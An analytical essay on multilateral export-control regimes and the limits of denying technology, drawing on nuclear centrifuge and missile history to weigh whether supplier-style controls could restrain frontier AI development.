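# Supplier regimes and domestic development: what export controls cannot restrain, from nuclear and missile programmes to frontier AI

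## What supplier regimes control and what they leave alone

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that coordinate their national export controls under agreed guidelines, without a treaty. Four regimes do most of this coordination today. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missile technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological technology, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of civilian goods that have military uses. Member states make a political commitment to each other that is not legally binding. The rules gain legal force only within each member state, because members implement the guidelines and control lists through their own national laws (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*).

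Supplier regimes aim to hinder a weapons programme in another state, the target, by refusing it things the programme needs. A transfer is any movement of goods, software or know-how from one state or its nationals to another. Denial is the refusal of a transfer for this purpose, and delay is the extra time the programme needs as a result. The target may respond with substitution, replacing the import it cannot get with a product of its own. Substitution is one form of domestic development, which means designing and producing a technology at home, whether or not the first parts or knowledge came from abroad.

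Supplier regimes are an obvious precedent for limiting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, without a treaty. Governments already control exports of the chips that provide compute, the processing power for training and running these models. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, either alone or by agreement, is more ambitious. Whether supplier regimes are a useful precedent for pacing depends on what their members have promised one another.

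### Nuclear, missile and dual-use controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of May 1974, which used technology supplied by Canada and the United States. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975, and a larger group published guidelines in 1978. The group then stopped meeting for more than a decade, which Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, attributes largely to France's refusal to make inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of sale. The guidelines now have two lists. The Trigger List covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and exporting them triggers a requirement for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Dual-Use List, which dates from 1992, covers equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. According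 to the group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), 48 governments take part, each decides on its own licences, and the NSG "does not have a mechanism for limiting supply".

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from April 1987, when the G7 countries announced guidelines they had negotiated in secret. It now has 35 members. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, trace the range to the Soviet Scud missile, which experts then took as the threshold for delivering a nuclear warhead. Members accept "a strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items. They have more discretion over Category II, which covers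 components, materials and missiles with the same range but a lighter payload. The MTCR absolutely prohibits only the export of production facilities for Category I items, so it restricts the means of making missiles more strictly than the missiles themselves. For all other exports, under the guidelines, "the decision to transfer remains the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government".

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western states restricted trade with the Soviet bloc until March 1994. It started work in 1996 and has 42 members, according to its *About Us* page. One of its two lists covers munitions, from tanks to ammunition. The other covers dual-use goods and has separate categories for electronics and computers, which makes Wassenaar the regime most relevant to AI hardware. Russia is a member, but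 China is not and belongs to only one of the four regimes, the NSG, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Each Wassenaar member again has "sole responsibility" for granting or refusing a transfer.

A supplier regime's control list takes effect only when governments put it into law. In September 2026 the European Commission added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's control list. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the full update carried over decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG made in 2025, plus further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

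Because members license exports independently, an order that one refuses may go to another. The MTCR has a "no-undercut" policy, under which members consult one another before they consider exporting an item that one of them has refused, and the NSG has a similar rule for dual-use goods. Wassenaar is looser. Its founding text, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), does not oblige members to refuse a sale that another has denied. For the more sensitive dual-use items only, a member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of a denial must tell the others within 60 days, but it can ship the goods before doing so.

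### The two gaps

All three sets of guidelines apply to transfers. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains the NSG's rules for nuclear items, under which "suppliers should authorise transfer" only under certain conditions. The MTCR's guidelines concern "transfers to any destination beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control". Wassenaar's members aim for "greater responsibility in transfers". None of this wording applies to an item that never leaves the country where it was built.

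The regimes therefore do not restrict their members' own programmes. Apart from conditions on admission, no guideline stops a member that refuses to sell a rocket engine from building a thousand of the same engines for its own forces. Alberque and Wright count this among the MTCR's weaknesses because members can "develop and expand existing domestic programs". The omission was deliberate, and Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, who advised two UN expert panels on missiles, writes in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* that the regime concentrated on the spread of missiles to new states and did not address improvements by states that already had them. Stewart found much the same in the early NSG. Its guidelines of the 1970s covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons, and one of Britain's stated objectives in 1975 was to leave its own status as a nuclear-weapon state unaffected. When the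 group drew up its dual-use controls in the early 1990s, at least some of the nuclear-armed members again took care that the new rules would not affect their weapons programmes.

The second gap is the target's domestic programme. A supplier can refuse to sell a centrifuge, but it has no control over one that the target designs and builds itself. The NSG learned this from Iraq, whose clandestine programme was, in Stewart's account, the main reason the group reconvened in 1991. According to the group's own history, a state had bought dual-use items, which the guidelines did not then cover, and used them to build items on the Trigger List. Members responded in 1992 by extending their controls from finished nuclear equipment to the machines and materials for making it. In 2004 they added a "catch-all" for unlisted items that may be destined for a nuclear weapons programme. Both changes make domestic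 production harder, but they still apply only to what the target buys.

Some conditions of sale apply inside the buyer's territory. Under the MTCR guidelines, a government that imports a sensitive item promises not to modify or replicate it without the supplier's consent. For established enrichment technology, NSG suppliers should seek terms that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". For any enrichment plant, they should also seek a binding undertaking that neither it nor any later plant using its technology will enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent. The broadest condition, which dates from 1992, is that a state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and material accounting) on all its peaceful nuclear activities before it can buy Trigger List items, including activities the supplier had nothing to do with.

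This gives suppliers some influence over domestic work, but only in a state that wants to buy from them, and members can relax the terms. In 2008 they agreed to permit nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and does not have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India pledged to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Its military facilities stayed outside the arrangement.

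The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, goes further than a supplier regime. Article I, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, resembles one, since it bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping others to make them. But Article II obliges every other party not to manufacture or acquire such weapons, and Article III adds verification through IAEA safeguards, which check that those parties are keeping the agreement. A non-nuclear party that builds a bomb entirely from domestic parts has therefore broken the treaty, even if no supplier has departed from a guideline. The treaty does not ban the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from manufacturing nuclear weapons.

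The NSG operates alongside a treaty that limits what most states may make. The MTCR has no such treaty alongside it, and no verification provisions of its own. AI resembles missiles more than nuclear weapons in that no treaty limits which models a state may train.

### A make-or-buy model

Suppose a programme is worth V to a government. It costs M if the government can import what it needs and H if everything has to come from home, with H larger than M. The government goes ahead when V exceeds the cost it faces, and export denial raises that cost from M to H. A programme with V below M would never have started, and one with V above H continues anyway, so denial stops only those with V between M and H.

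Suppose M = 4 and H = 8, which are illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. A state with V = 10 would have gained 6 with imports. Under denial it gains only 2, but it still builds, at twice the cost. A state with V = 6 would lose 2 by building at home, so it gives up. Then learning lowers H to 5, perhaps because the state's engineers gain experience in neighbouring industries or because other countries publish their methods. The state with V = 6 would now gain 1 by building, so it builds.

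| Worth of the programme (V) | Imports available (cost 4) | Denial (cost 8) | Denial after learning (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No programme | No programme | No programme |
| 6 | Builds, gains 2 | Gives up | Builds, gains 1 |
| 10 | Builds, gains 6 | Builds, gains 2 | Builds, gains 5 |

Denial could at first stop any programme worth between 4 and 8, but after the learning it can stop only those worth between 4 and 5.

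Published judgements of the regimes fit this model fairly well. Alberque and Wright think that a state which decides to acquire advanced missiles and is willing to accept the burdens will probably succeed, which is the case where V exceeds H. Brockmann is more favourable and thinks that well-designed controls can frustrate a programme or make it more expensive and diplomatically damaging. The model allows for both outcomes. Much of the disagreement about denial is about how high H is for a given technology and how fast it falls.

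The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that denial is rarely complete. A smuggler or a non-member willing to supply the programme at a total cost of 5 makes denial fail just as learning does, so it matters who belongs to a regime. H also depends on what the control lists cover. When the NSG extended its controls to dual-use equipment, it raised the cost of making nuclear equipment at home.

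Denial can also affect V. Sidhu quotes an official Indian justification for the country's missile programme that included reducing India's vulnerability to "embargoes/denial regimes", and suggests that the MTCR may have strengthened waning domestic support for such programmes in several countries. If denial raised V from 6 to 9 in the example, the second state would build even at a cost of 8. The model also leaves out time. A state that builds at a cost of 8 may finish years later than it would have with imports, and the model doesn't count any benefit from that delay.

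In the model, a regime does not change what its members' own programmes cost or are worth to them, because nobody is denying them anything.

### Chip exports, model exports and AI development

Of the policies often grouped together as AI controls, limiting chip exports is the closest to what supplier regimes do, although the main controls on China since 2022 have come from the United States and a few allies acting outside the regimes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule issued in November, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk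 of diversion, but exempts American companies there if they meet reporting requirements. The rule is meant to stop particular foreign companies from training advanced models on American technology, and it does not cover an American company that trains a larger model at home, because that involves no export.

Export controls on AI models restrict the finished product, either a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or access to the model over a network. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models. The government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in the November rule. Withholding models can encourage the domestic development that withholding chips can hinder. A state that cannot buy access to a good model has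 more reason to train its own, and if it can still buy chips, it also has the means.

Limiting AI development would mean restraining training, wherever the chips came from and whether or not anyone exports the result. The restraint would fall first on the companies and states with the most capable models, several of which are also suppliers. Verification would also change, because inspectors would need to know what is running in data centres that already have their chips, whereas licensing officers examine proposed shipments. The NSG, MTCR and Wassenaar guidelines do not oblige members to limit their own domestic development. Article II of the NPT does limit what states may make at home, but it binds only states that ratified the treaty.

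## The view that denial fails as a technology matures

Denial stops fewer programmes as a technology becomes easier to build at home. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that gas centrifuges, the standard machines for enriching uranium, are already too easy to build for denial to work. He thinks nearly any state can now make a basic one without foreign help or controlled imports.

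The basic centrifuge has changed little since the 1960s, and a bomb still needs the same material. Meanwhile, machine tools, engineering skill and access to published research have improved almost everywhere, mostly for reasons unrelated to weapons. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, Kemp writes that the technologies for making nuclear weapons "have remained static" while states' own capabilities have grown for half a century. Because the task gets no harder, eventually only states that cannot run a research programme at all will fail at it. Stricter enforcement would not change this, because a state seeking a bomb now needs little that a supplier could recognise as sensitive.

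Kemp's argument concerns a fixed level of capability, so it applies only partly to AI. A state that can cheaply reproduce last year's model has still not reached the frontier. The argument applies better to the spread of a particular dangerous capability. If the cost of training a model with that capability kept falling, denying chips would stop fewer and fewer states from acquiring it, even if the leaders stayed well ahead.

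### How the centrifuge came within reach

A bomb needs uranium with a much higher share of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, than natural uranium has. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges during the Second World War, but they kept breaking down, so it turned to gaseous diffusion. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), compares the Oak Ridge plant with a small centrifuge plant for making one bomb a year. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a centrifuge plant, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

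Knowledge of how to build centrifuges spread early. The Soviet Union developed a simple and reliable centrifuge by 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists, who took the principles home when they left in 1956. One of them, Gernot Zippe, repeated the work in the United States from 1958, and the US government published his reports even though it regarded its own centrifuge research as secret. Kemp tells this history in a chapter of Henry Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense*, and says that almost all the centrifuge programmes that began over the next two decades, in countries including Israel, France, India and Brazil, started from those reports.

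Manufacturing then became easier too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* attributes the spread of production to the wider availability of strong materials and precise machine tools. A government that wants a few bombs can also tolerate inefficient centrifuges, because it does not have to compete on price as a company selling reactor fuel does. Controls on the best centrifuges therefore do little to stop a state from making cruder ones that are adequate for weapons.

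### The record of twenty countries

Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programmes. It also drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and on an analysis of what the machine requires. His article refers to 20 countries. In Sokolski's collection, he writes that 17 of the 20 started with small, simple machines and that 14 succeeded without foreign assistance. Nextgov, citing the article, also gives 14, while Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives 13 in his review, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

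The discrepancy matters less than what Kemp means by "without foreign assistance". Most of these programmes had no foreign engineers or equipment, but they had the American reports. Their domestic development began with a transfer of know-how that the supplier allowed by mistake and could not take back. The record therefore supports the claim that denial fails once the basic knowledge is public, but it is weaker evidence about a technology whose basic knowledge is still secret.

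The early American and British centrifuge programmes never had more than 15 technical staff each, and both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's was the slowest of the independent programmes, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six. Across the unaided programmes with known dates, the average was 25 months, give or take 11. Kemp estimates that production would then need perhaps 15 to 30 workers, many of them unskilled. Based on a German firm's early price, he estimates that the centrifuges for a small weapons plant would cost under $10 million in 2012 money, although the building, piping and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges. These figures exclude the work of turning enriched uranium into a weapon.

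Generalising from this sample is a problem because it consists of countries that pursued centrifuges and, with few exceptions, got them. It leaves out any government that looked at the cost of building at home and gave up, which in the make-or-buy model is the only kind of state that denial stops. Kemp criticises other analysts for drawing lessons only from recent cases of proliferation, and his longer history is an improvement, but it still cannot show how many states denial discouraged. Many of the countries on his list were also well industrialised when they began. His view that the centrifuge is probably within the reach of nearly any country is an inference from how few people and tools the work took.

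Libya is the clearest exception to Kemp's account, and Iraq is possibly another. Kemp told MIT News that their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held them back, and that barriers to technology can make such internal weaknesses worse. Libya bought help on the black market and still failed, largely because it could not organise a stable development programme. Kemp nevertheless counts it among the twenty countries that successfully acquired centrifuges. He expects only a small subset of future programmes to suffer from such weak institutions. *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, counts only three successes among the ten more recent weapons projects, which suggests that the problem may be more common than Kemp expects.

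Scholars also disagree about the states that worry suppliers most. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea "did not have the indigenous abilities to make gas centrifuges" and relied on illicit and questionable procurement abroad. Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran had programmes of their own before they got outside help, and that the help was often poor. If he is wrong about those countries, denial could still matter a great deal in the cases it was designed for, even though Sweden and Australia needed no help.

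If he is right, denial can also make programmes harder to detect, because a state that builds everything itself avoids dealing with sellers whom foreign intelligence agencies may already be watching. The United States learned of the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants only when Russia disclosed them, some 34 years after the first one opened in 1957. Libya's programme went undetected for about 16 years, and much of what American intelligence eventually knew about it concerned its purchases. In Sokolski's collection, Kemp warns that shutting down black markets may push future programmes towards domestic work that is harder to find. "Catch-all" controls on unlisted goods don't solve this, because a government can apply them only if it already suspects the buyer.

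### What Washington foresaw

American officials reached a similar conclusion more than fifty years before Kemp's article. In February 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) published the report and a summary of the company's revised 1964 study. Both studies sorted countries by industrial development and estimated how long each group would take to produce highly enriched uranium.

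| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden or West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years, with some imported equipment | 7 years, with some imported equipment |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

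These studies only partly support Kemp. Union Carbide expected the technology to spread and thought a plant would be easy to hide, but by 1964 it had become more pessimistic about how quickly a country could build one. It also thought that countries with little industry, among which it included Pakistan, could not develop centrifuges by themselves. The revised figures imply that keeping American knowledge secret would delay the other two groups by two or three years. Kemp's argument that the situation has changed since then depends on the later spread of tools and information, which Union Carbide could not have measured.

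Washington had already tried denial. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. The occupation authorities refused because the State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", but West Germany supplied the machines after the occupation ended. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that a State Department official told Congress in 1960 that the centrifuges were "slightly obsolete" and gave no particular cause for concern.

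The second attempt was broader. During 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement to classify new centrifuge research. It was close to a supplier regime in form, and it had difficulties from the start. West German officials feared that secrecy would make a civilian programme look like a military one. Within weeks of the first talks, someone leaked news of them to a trade newsletter. British experts pointed out that published research was already enough to build centrifuges that, though inefficient, could make bomb material. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", but that it was "worth trying".

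Nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade, by Kemp's account, and in the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Dutch designs. The secrecy may still have had some effect, since the agreement applied to new developments and Kemp himself thinks that controls can limit access to high-performance machines. But the agreement could not withdraw what scientists had already published. It also restricted only who could learn from the four governments' research, and those governments went on improving centrifuges.

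### When denial prompts domestic production

A stronger claim is that denial not only becomes ineffective but also causes the domestic development it is meant to prevent, by making a home-grown supply more valuable. The history of centrifuges offers some support for this. The Dutch and West German programmes had the commercial purpose of ending dependence on American enriched uranium. McCone saw the connection and suggested flooding the market with cheap American reactor fuel so that fewer countries would make their own. But in 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. Kemp thinks this strengthened other countries' belief in self-sufficiency. The pause was not meant to hinder anyone's weapons programme, but it showed customers the risk of relying on a single supplier, as deliberate denial would have.

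Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, examine a non-nuclear case. Australia wanted electronic warfare self-protection equipment to help its fighter aircraft detect and counter threats such as guided missiles. The United States refused access to the technology, and Australia spent many years developing a substitute, with some success. The United States eventually granted access. In 2009 Australia abandoned its own research and development on such equipment for fast jets.

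The first half of this story fits the claim that denial prompts substitution. The second half suggests that the substitute may not last once imports become available, as the make-or-buy model also predicts for a product that costs more to make at home. Hall and Wylie leave open whether the Australian work persuaded Washington to relent, though they think such efforts can put pressure on a supplier. They warn that countries trying to get round export controls should expect high costs and uncertain results.

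A single case between close allies is weak evidence. The United States could change its mind about Australia at little risk, and Australia could then drop its programme at little risk. A target that expects its supplier to remain hostile has more reason to keep paying for a domestic industry, even an inefficient one. The effect of denying AI chips on domestic investment may therefore depend on how long the target expects the controls to last, as well as on how strict they are.

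### Working on motives

Kemp proposes putting more effort into reducing the demand for nuclear weapons. If a state wants them because it feels threatened, other governments would try to reduce the threat or offer security guarantees. If it wants them for status, they would try to have leaders who seek them held in contempt. He told MIT News that the stigma attached to chemical and biological weapons is a useful precedent, and that building a similar one for nuclear weapons would require seriously examining the value of America's own arsenal. He does not propose abolishing export controls. Jenkins notes that Kemp accepts they make a programme harder by forcing a state to solve technical problems itself.

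Diplomacy also has a mixed record. Kemp thinks pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea because they depended for their security on a state that opposed proliferation, but that it failed with Pakistan and Iran. Libya gave up its programme in exchange for sanctions relief and better relations. North Korea accepted incentives in 1994, but it later resumed its weapons programme, which Kemp attributes to a failure to address the country's underlying motives.

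Kemp is also sceptical of measures that try to remove the peaceful justification for enrichment, such as international fuel banks, which would guarantee a supply of reactor fuel to countries without their own enrichment plants. He compares enrichment with reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. In the 1970s a voluntary norm against reprocessing stopped several plants from being completed, and the United States led by abandoning its own efforts. Kemp thinks this norm was easier to sustain because reprocessing made almost no economic sense, whereas enrichment is useful to any country with reactors that need enriched fuel. Frontier AI resembles enrichment in this respect, because companies and governments want it for many ordinary purposes. A norm against developing it would require them to give up those uses as well as a weapon.

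The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden are all on Kemp's list of twenty countries with centrifuges, but none has built a nuclear weapon. This shows that the capability does not inevitably lead to a bomb, but not what stopped these countries from building one. Kemp suggests that they valued their economic and political ties with countries such as the United States, faced no pressing threat, and respected the norm against nuclear weapons. Most of these conditions applied to most of these countries at the same time, so a history of centrifuge programmes cannot separate their effects. Kemp acknowledges that the "specific causes of proliferation abstinence lie beyond the scope of this article".

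Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his count, only nine states are known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining it, and all but Iraq and Syria abandoned them well short of a weapon, by choice or under persuasion. He thinks members value the security they gain from one another's restraint and do not want an arms race with their neighbours. If he is right, some of the restraint that Kemp attributes to motives depended on a binding promise not to build weapons at home, backed by inspections. Governments trying to pace frontier AI without a treaty would need another way to assure one another that they were holding back.

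## The view that delay is worth having

Defenders of export controls can accept much of Kemp's argument. They claim only that denial makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail, and that other governments can use the extra time. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, concluded that export controls "cannot completely block such proliferation" but can "buy valuable time" for broader efforts to take effect. Richard Cupitt agreed in *Export Controls and Missile Technology Transfers*, a paper for the Rumsfeld Commission, which assessed the missile threat to the United States in 1998. "Export controls, at best, buy time," he wrote, and he thought the future threat would depend heavily on how the United States and its partners used that time.

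One objection to export controls is that they only delay the inevitable. New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* replies that nobody faults doctors for prolonging lives just because they cannot cure mortality. The comparison is partly fair, but it is much harder to measure how much delay export controls cause than how long patients live.

### How denial causes delay

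Even partly enforced controls can delay a programme. Suppose a government finds a smuggler who will sell it a restricted machine tool. The government will probably pay more than the market price, and it may get only two machines when it needs twenty. No technician will come to repair a machine that breaks down. Engineers may have to switch to a costlier production method that does not need the machine. If a foreign intelligence agency learns of the purchase, suppliers also find out which programme to watch. The Office of Technology Assessment gave all of these as reasons why partly enforced controls are still useful.

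It thought the size of the effect depended on the weapon. Denial was most likely to work against nuclear weapons, because the material for a bomb is difficult and costly to make. Denial would do less against chemical weapons, since the technology for making them was spreading along with ordinary industry, and little against biological weapons, since food and drug companies use the same basic equipment. Missile controls could not stop a country from delivering a weapon by aircraft or short-range missile, but they might keep it from acquiring precision guidance or multi-stage rockets.

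The office also suggested that without export controls, South Africa might have built dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six and been less willing to give them up, and Iraq might have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It also suggested that denial probably helped to slow the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes until both countries were ready to join the nonproliferation regime. These are counterfactual judgements, and the office conceded that the cost and delay were "probably impossible to quantify, or even to estimate qualitatively".

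Cupitt had more direct evidence, from conversations with officials involved in missile programmes in China, India, Ukraine and Russia. He reports that multilateral controls had delayed or prevented their access to many missile technologies, or made it more expensive. An official at a Chinese rocket academy told him that "our lab does not get the US technology we want". Cupitt does not report how much time any programme lost, or whether the lab found a substitute.

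The make-or-buy model leaves out the value of time, but it is easy to add. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a government loses interest in a weapon, because its leader falls, a rival makes peace or someone offers it a good enough deal. A delay of d years then gives a chance of 1 − 0.95^d that the government gives up before it finishes, or about 23 per cent for five years and 40 per cent for ten. If the annual chance is 1 per cent, the figure for five years falls to about 5 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why someone who expects governments to change their minds will value delay more than someone who does not.

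This reasoning is harder to apply to frontier AI, because a country is unlikely to lose interest in a technology with so many ordinary uses. Delay would need another purpose, such as giving governments time to negotiate or developers time to improve their safeguards, and it would be wasted if they did neither.

### Competition among nuclear suppliers

Denial causes little delay if another supplier makes the sale. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe builds a theory on this point that tries to explain why only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons. The theory has three kinds of actor. Buyers want the means to make a bomb, suppliers want to sell nuclear technology, and "thwarters", the great powers, want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

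Suppliers care most about market share, so each worries about losing its customer to a rival. A buyer can exploit this by playing suppliers off against one another. Even a buyer that talks to only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows it has competitors. Suppliers respond by lowering prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme, and by relaxing their conditions on how the buyer may use the technology. They may also offer bigger reactors, which produce more spent fuel, from which plutonium can be extracted.

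More suppliers give the buyer many more ways to do this. A buyer that invites r of n suppliers to bid against each other can choose among n!/(r!(n − r)!) groups. For four bidders, that is 5 groups if there are five suppliers and 210 if there are ten.

The great powers can end this competition by organising suppliers into a cartel whose members all follow the same rules. The most important rule bars members from selling plants for enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that yield material for a bomb. Another requires inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. Gheorghe thinks that sanctions and military strikes are likely to fail without a cartel, because a willing supplier can still sell to a state under sanctions or replace a plant that has been bombed.

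Whether the great powers can organise a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete for security. A single dominant power can put pressure on suppliers without needing anyone's agreement. Two powers can cooperate if their rivalry is mild, but have reasons to undermine each other if it is bitter. Cooperation is harder still among several bitter rivals, because more governments have to agree and any of them can block a decision. Gheorghe compares these predictions with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons in each period.

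| Period | Great powers | Predicted control of the market | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | 1, while South Africa disarmed |
| After 2014 | Several, in growing rivalry | Very weak if the rivalry is intense | Forecast: a sharp rise |

The periods differ in length, but the yearly rate also fell. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years in the first period, about every eight years in the second, and once in the 24 years of the third.

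India bought nuclear technology in the first period. Its officials let Washington, Moscow, London and Paris know that other suppliers were interested. Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor. Canada sold it a larger one, for which the United States provided heavy water, and an American firm helped with a plant for extracting plutonium. According to Gheorghe, the Canadian reactor and the American reprocessing technology were essential for producing the plutonium used in India's 1974 test.

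South Korea started too late. It began to seek a nuclear option in 1969, after President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence, and it approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for reactors. American officials got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to stop funding the reactors that the United States had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. American analysts had estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years, but Gheorghe thinks it could no longer do so after losing the French and Canadian deals.

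This is good evidence that denial can stop a programme, but weaker evidence that a cartel stopped this one. The NSG adopted its first guidelines in the same month that Seoul began to back down, so most of the pressure must have come from American bargaining with two suppliers and with Seoul itself, which relied on American protection. Gheorghe also describes the NSG as highly effective in the late Cold War, but according to Stewart's history, the group stopped meeting for more than a decade after 1978. Its members could still apply the guidelines without meeting, but the long gap fits poorly with a theory in which cartels work through constant consultation.

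Three periods are also too few to isolate a cause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and IAEA inspections expanded with it. Gheorghe accepts that the treaty, the inspections and the NSG worked together, and considers the NSG the most important. Her counts fit that judgement, but they would look the same if the treaty had been the most important.

Her forecast for a multipolar world is pessimistic. By 2019 China was opposing India's admission to the NSG and selling nuclear technology to Pakistan in breach of one of the group's rules. Saudi Arabia was seeking reactors and enrichment technology from several competing suppliers. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) had warned that traditional nonproliferation tools have little effect on exports from newer suppliers such as North Korea, although in some cases they may slow weapons development or raise its cost.

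If Gheorghe's theory is right, controls on AI chips will be hard to sustain while the United States and China are intense rivals, because each can gain customers by selling what the other refuses to sell. Pacing would be even harder, because the governments that would have to organise a cartel are still competing to develop the technology it would restrict, whereas the great powers in Gheorghe's theory already have nuclear weapons and want to keep others from getting them.

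### Why weapons projects slowed down

Nuclear weapons projects have become slower and more likely to fail, which seems to support the case for denial. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans compared 17 projects that began with a firm decision to build a bomb. He timed each from that decision to the first successful test, to the first usable weapon in the rare cases without a test, or to the point when the government gave up.

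All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun since then succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Six governments abandoned theirs, and Iran's was unresolved when Hymans wrote. The 17-year average combines very different cases: South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Without North Korea, it would be between 11 and 12. The fall in the success rate is therefore better evidence of a slowdown than the exact increase in time. Hymans warns that every list of past projects is unreliable because governments hide what they do, though he finds the same trend in the other lists.

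Kemp's centrifuge histories, in which small teams often had a working design in about two years, do not contradict this, because a centrifuge is one part of a weapons project and a country can master it and still fail at the rest.

Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to bad management. In his view, scientists build bombs efficiently when political leaders give them resources and let them control their own work. The early projects were mostly in developed countries, whose institutions discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions. Most later projects were in countries where a ruler could promote loyalists, impose deadlines and overrule engineers. China is an exception, but he thinks it supports his case because it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting, thanks to a general who protected his experts from Mao's politics. Iraq spent about a billion dollars during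 the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. A shortage of money does not explain the pattern, because the countries that failed had a higher average income per person when they started than those that succeeded.

Hymans also argues from timing. In *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, he writes that inspections and export bans were "quite feeble until the early 1990s", yet the slowdown was already evident in the 1970s and 1980s. Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence agencies knew about Iraq's large weapons project until the 1991 Gulf War. The NSG's dual-use controls, introduced in 1992, cannot have caused a slowdown that started twenty years earlier.

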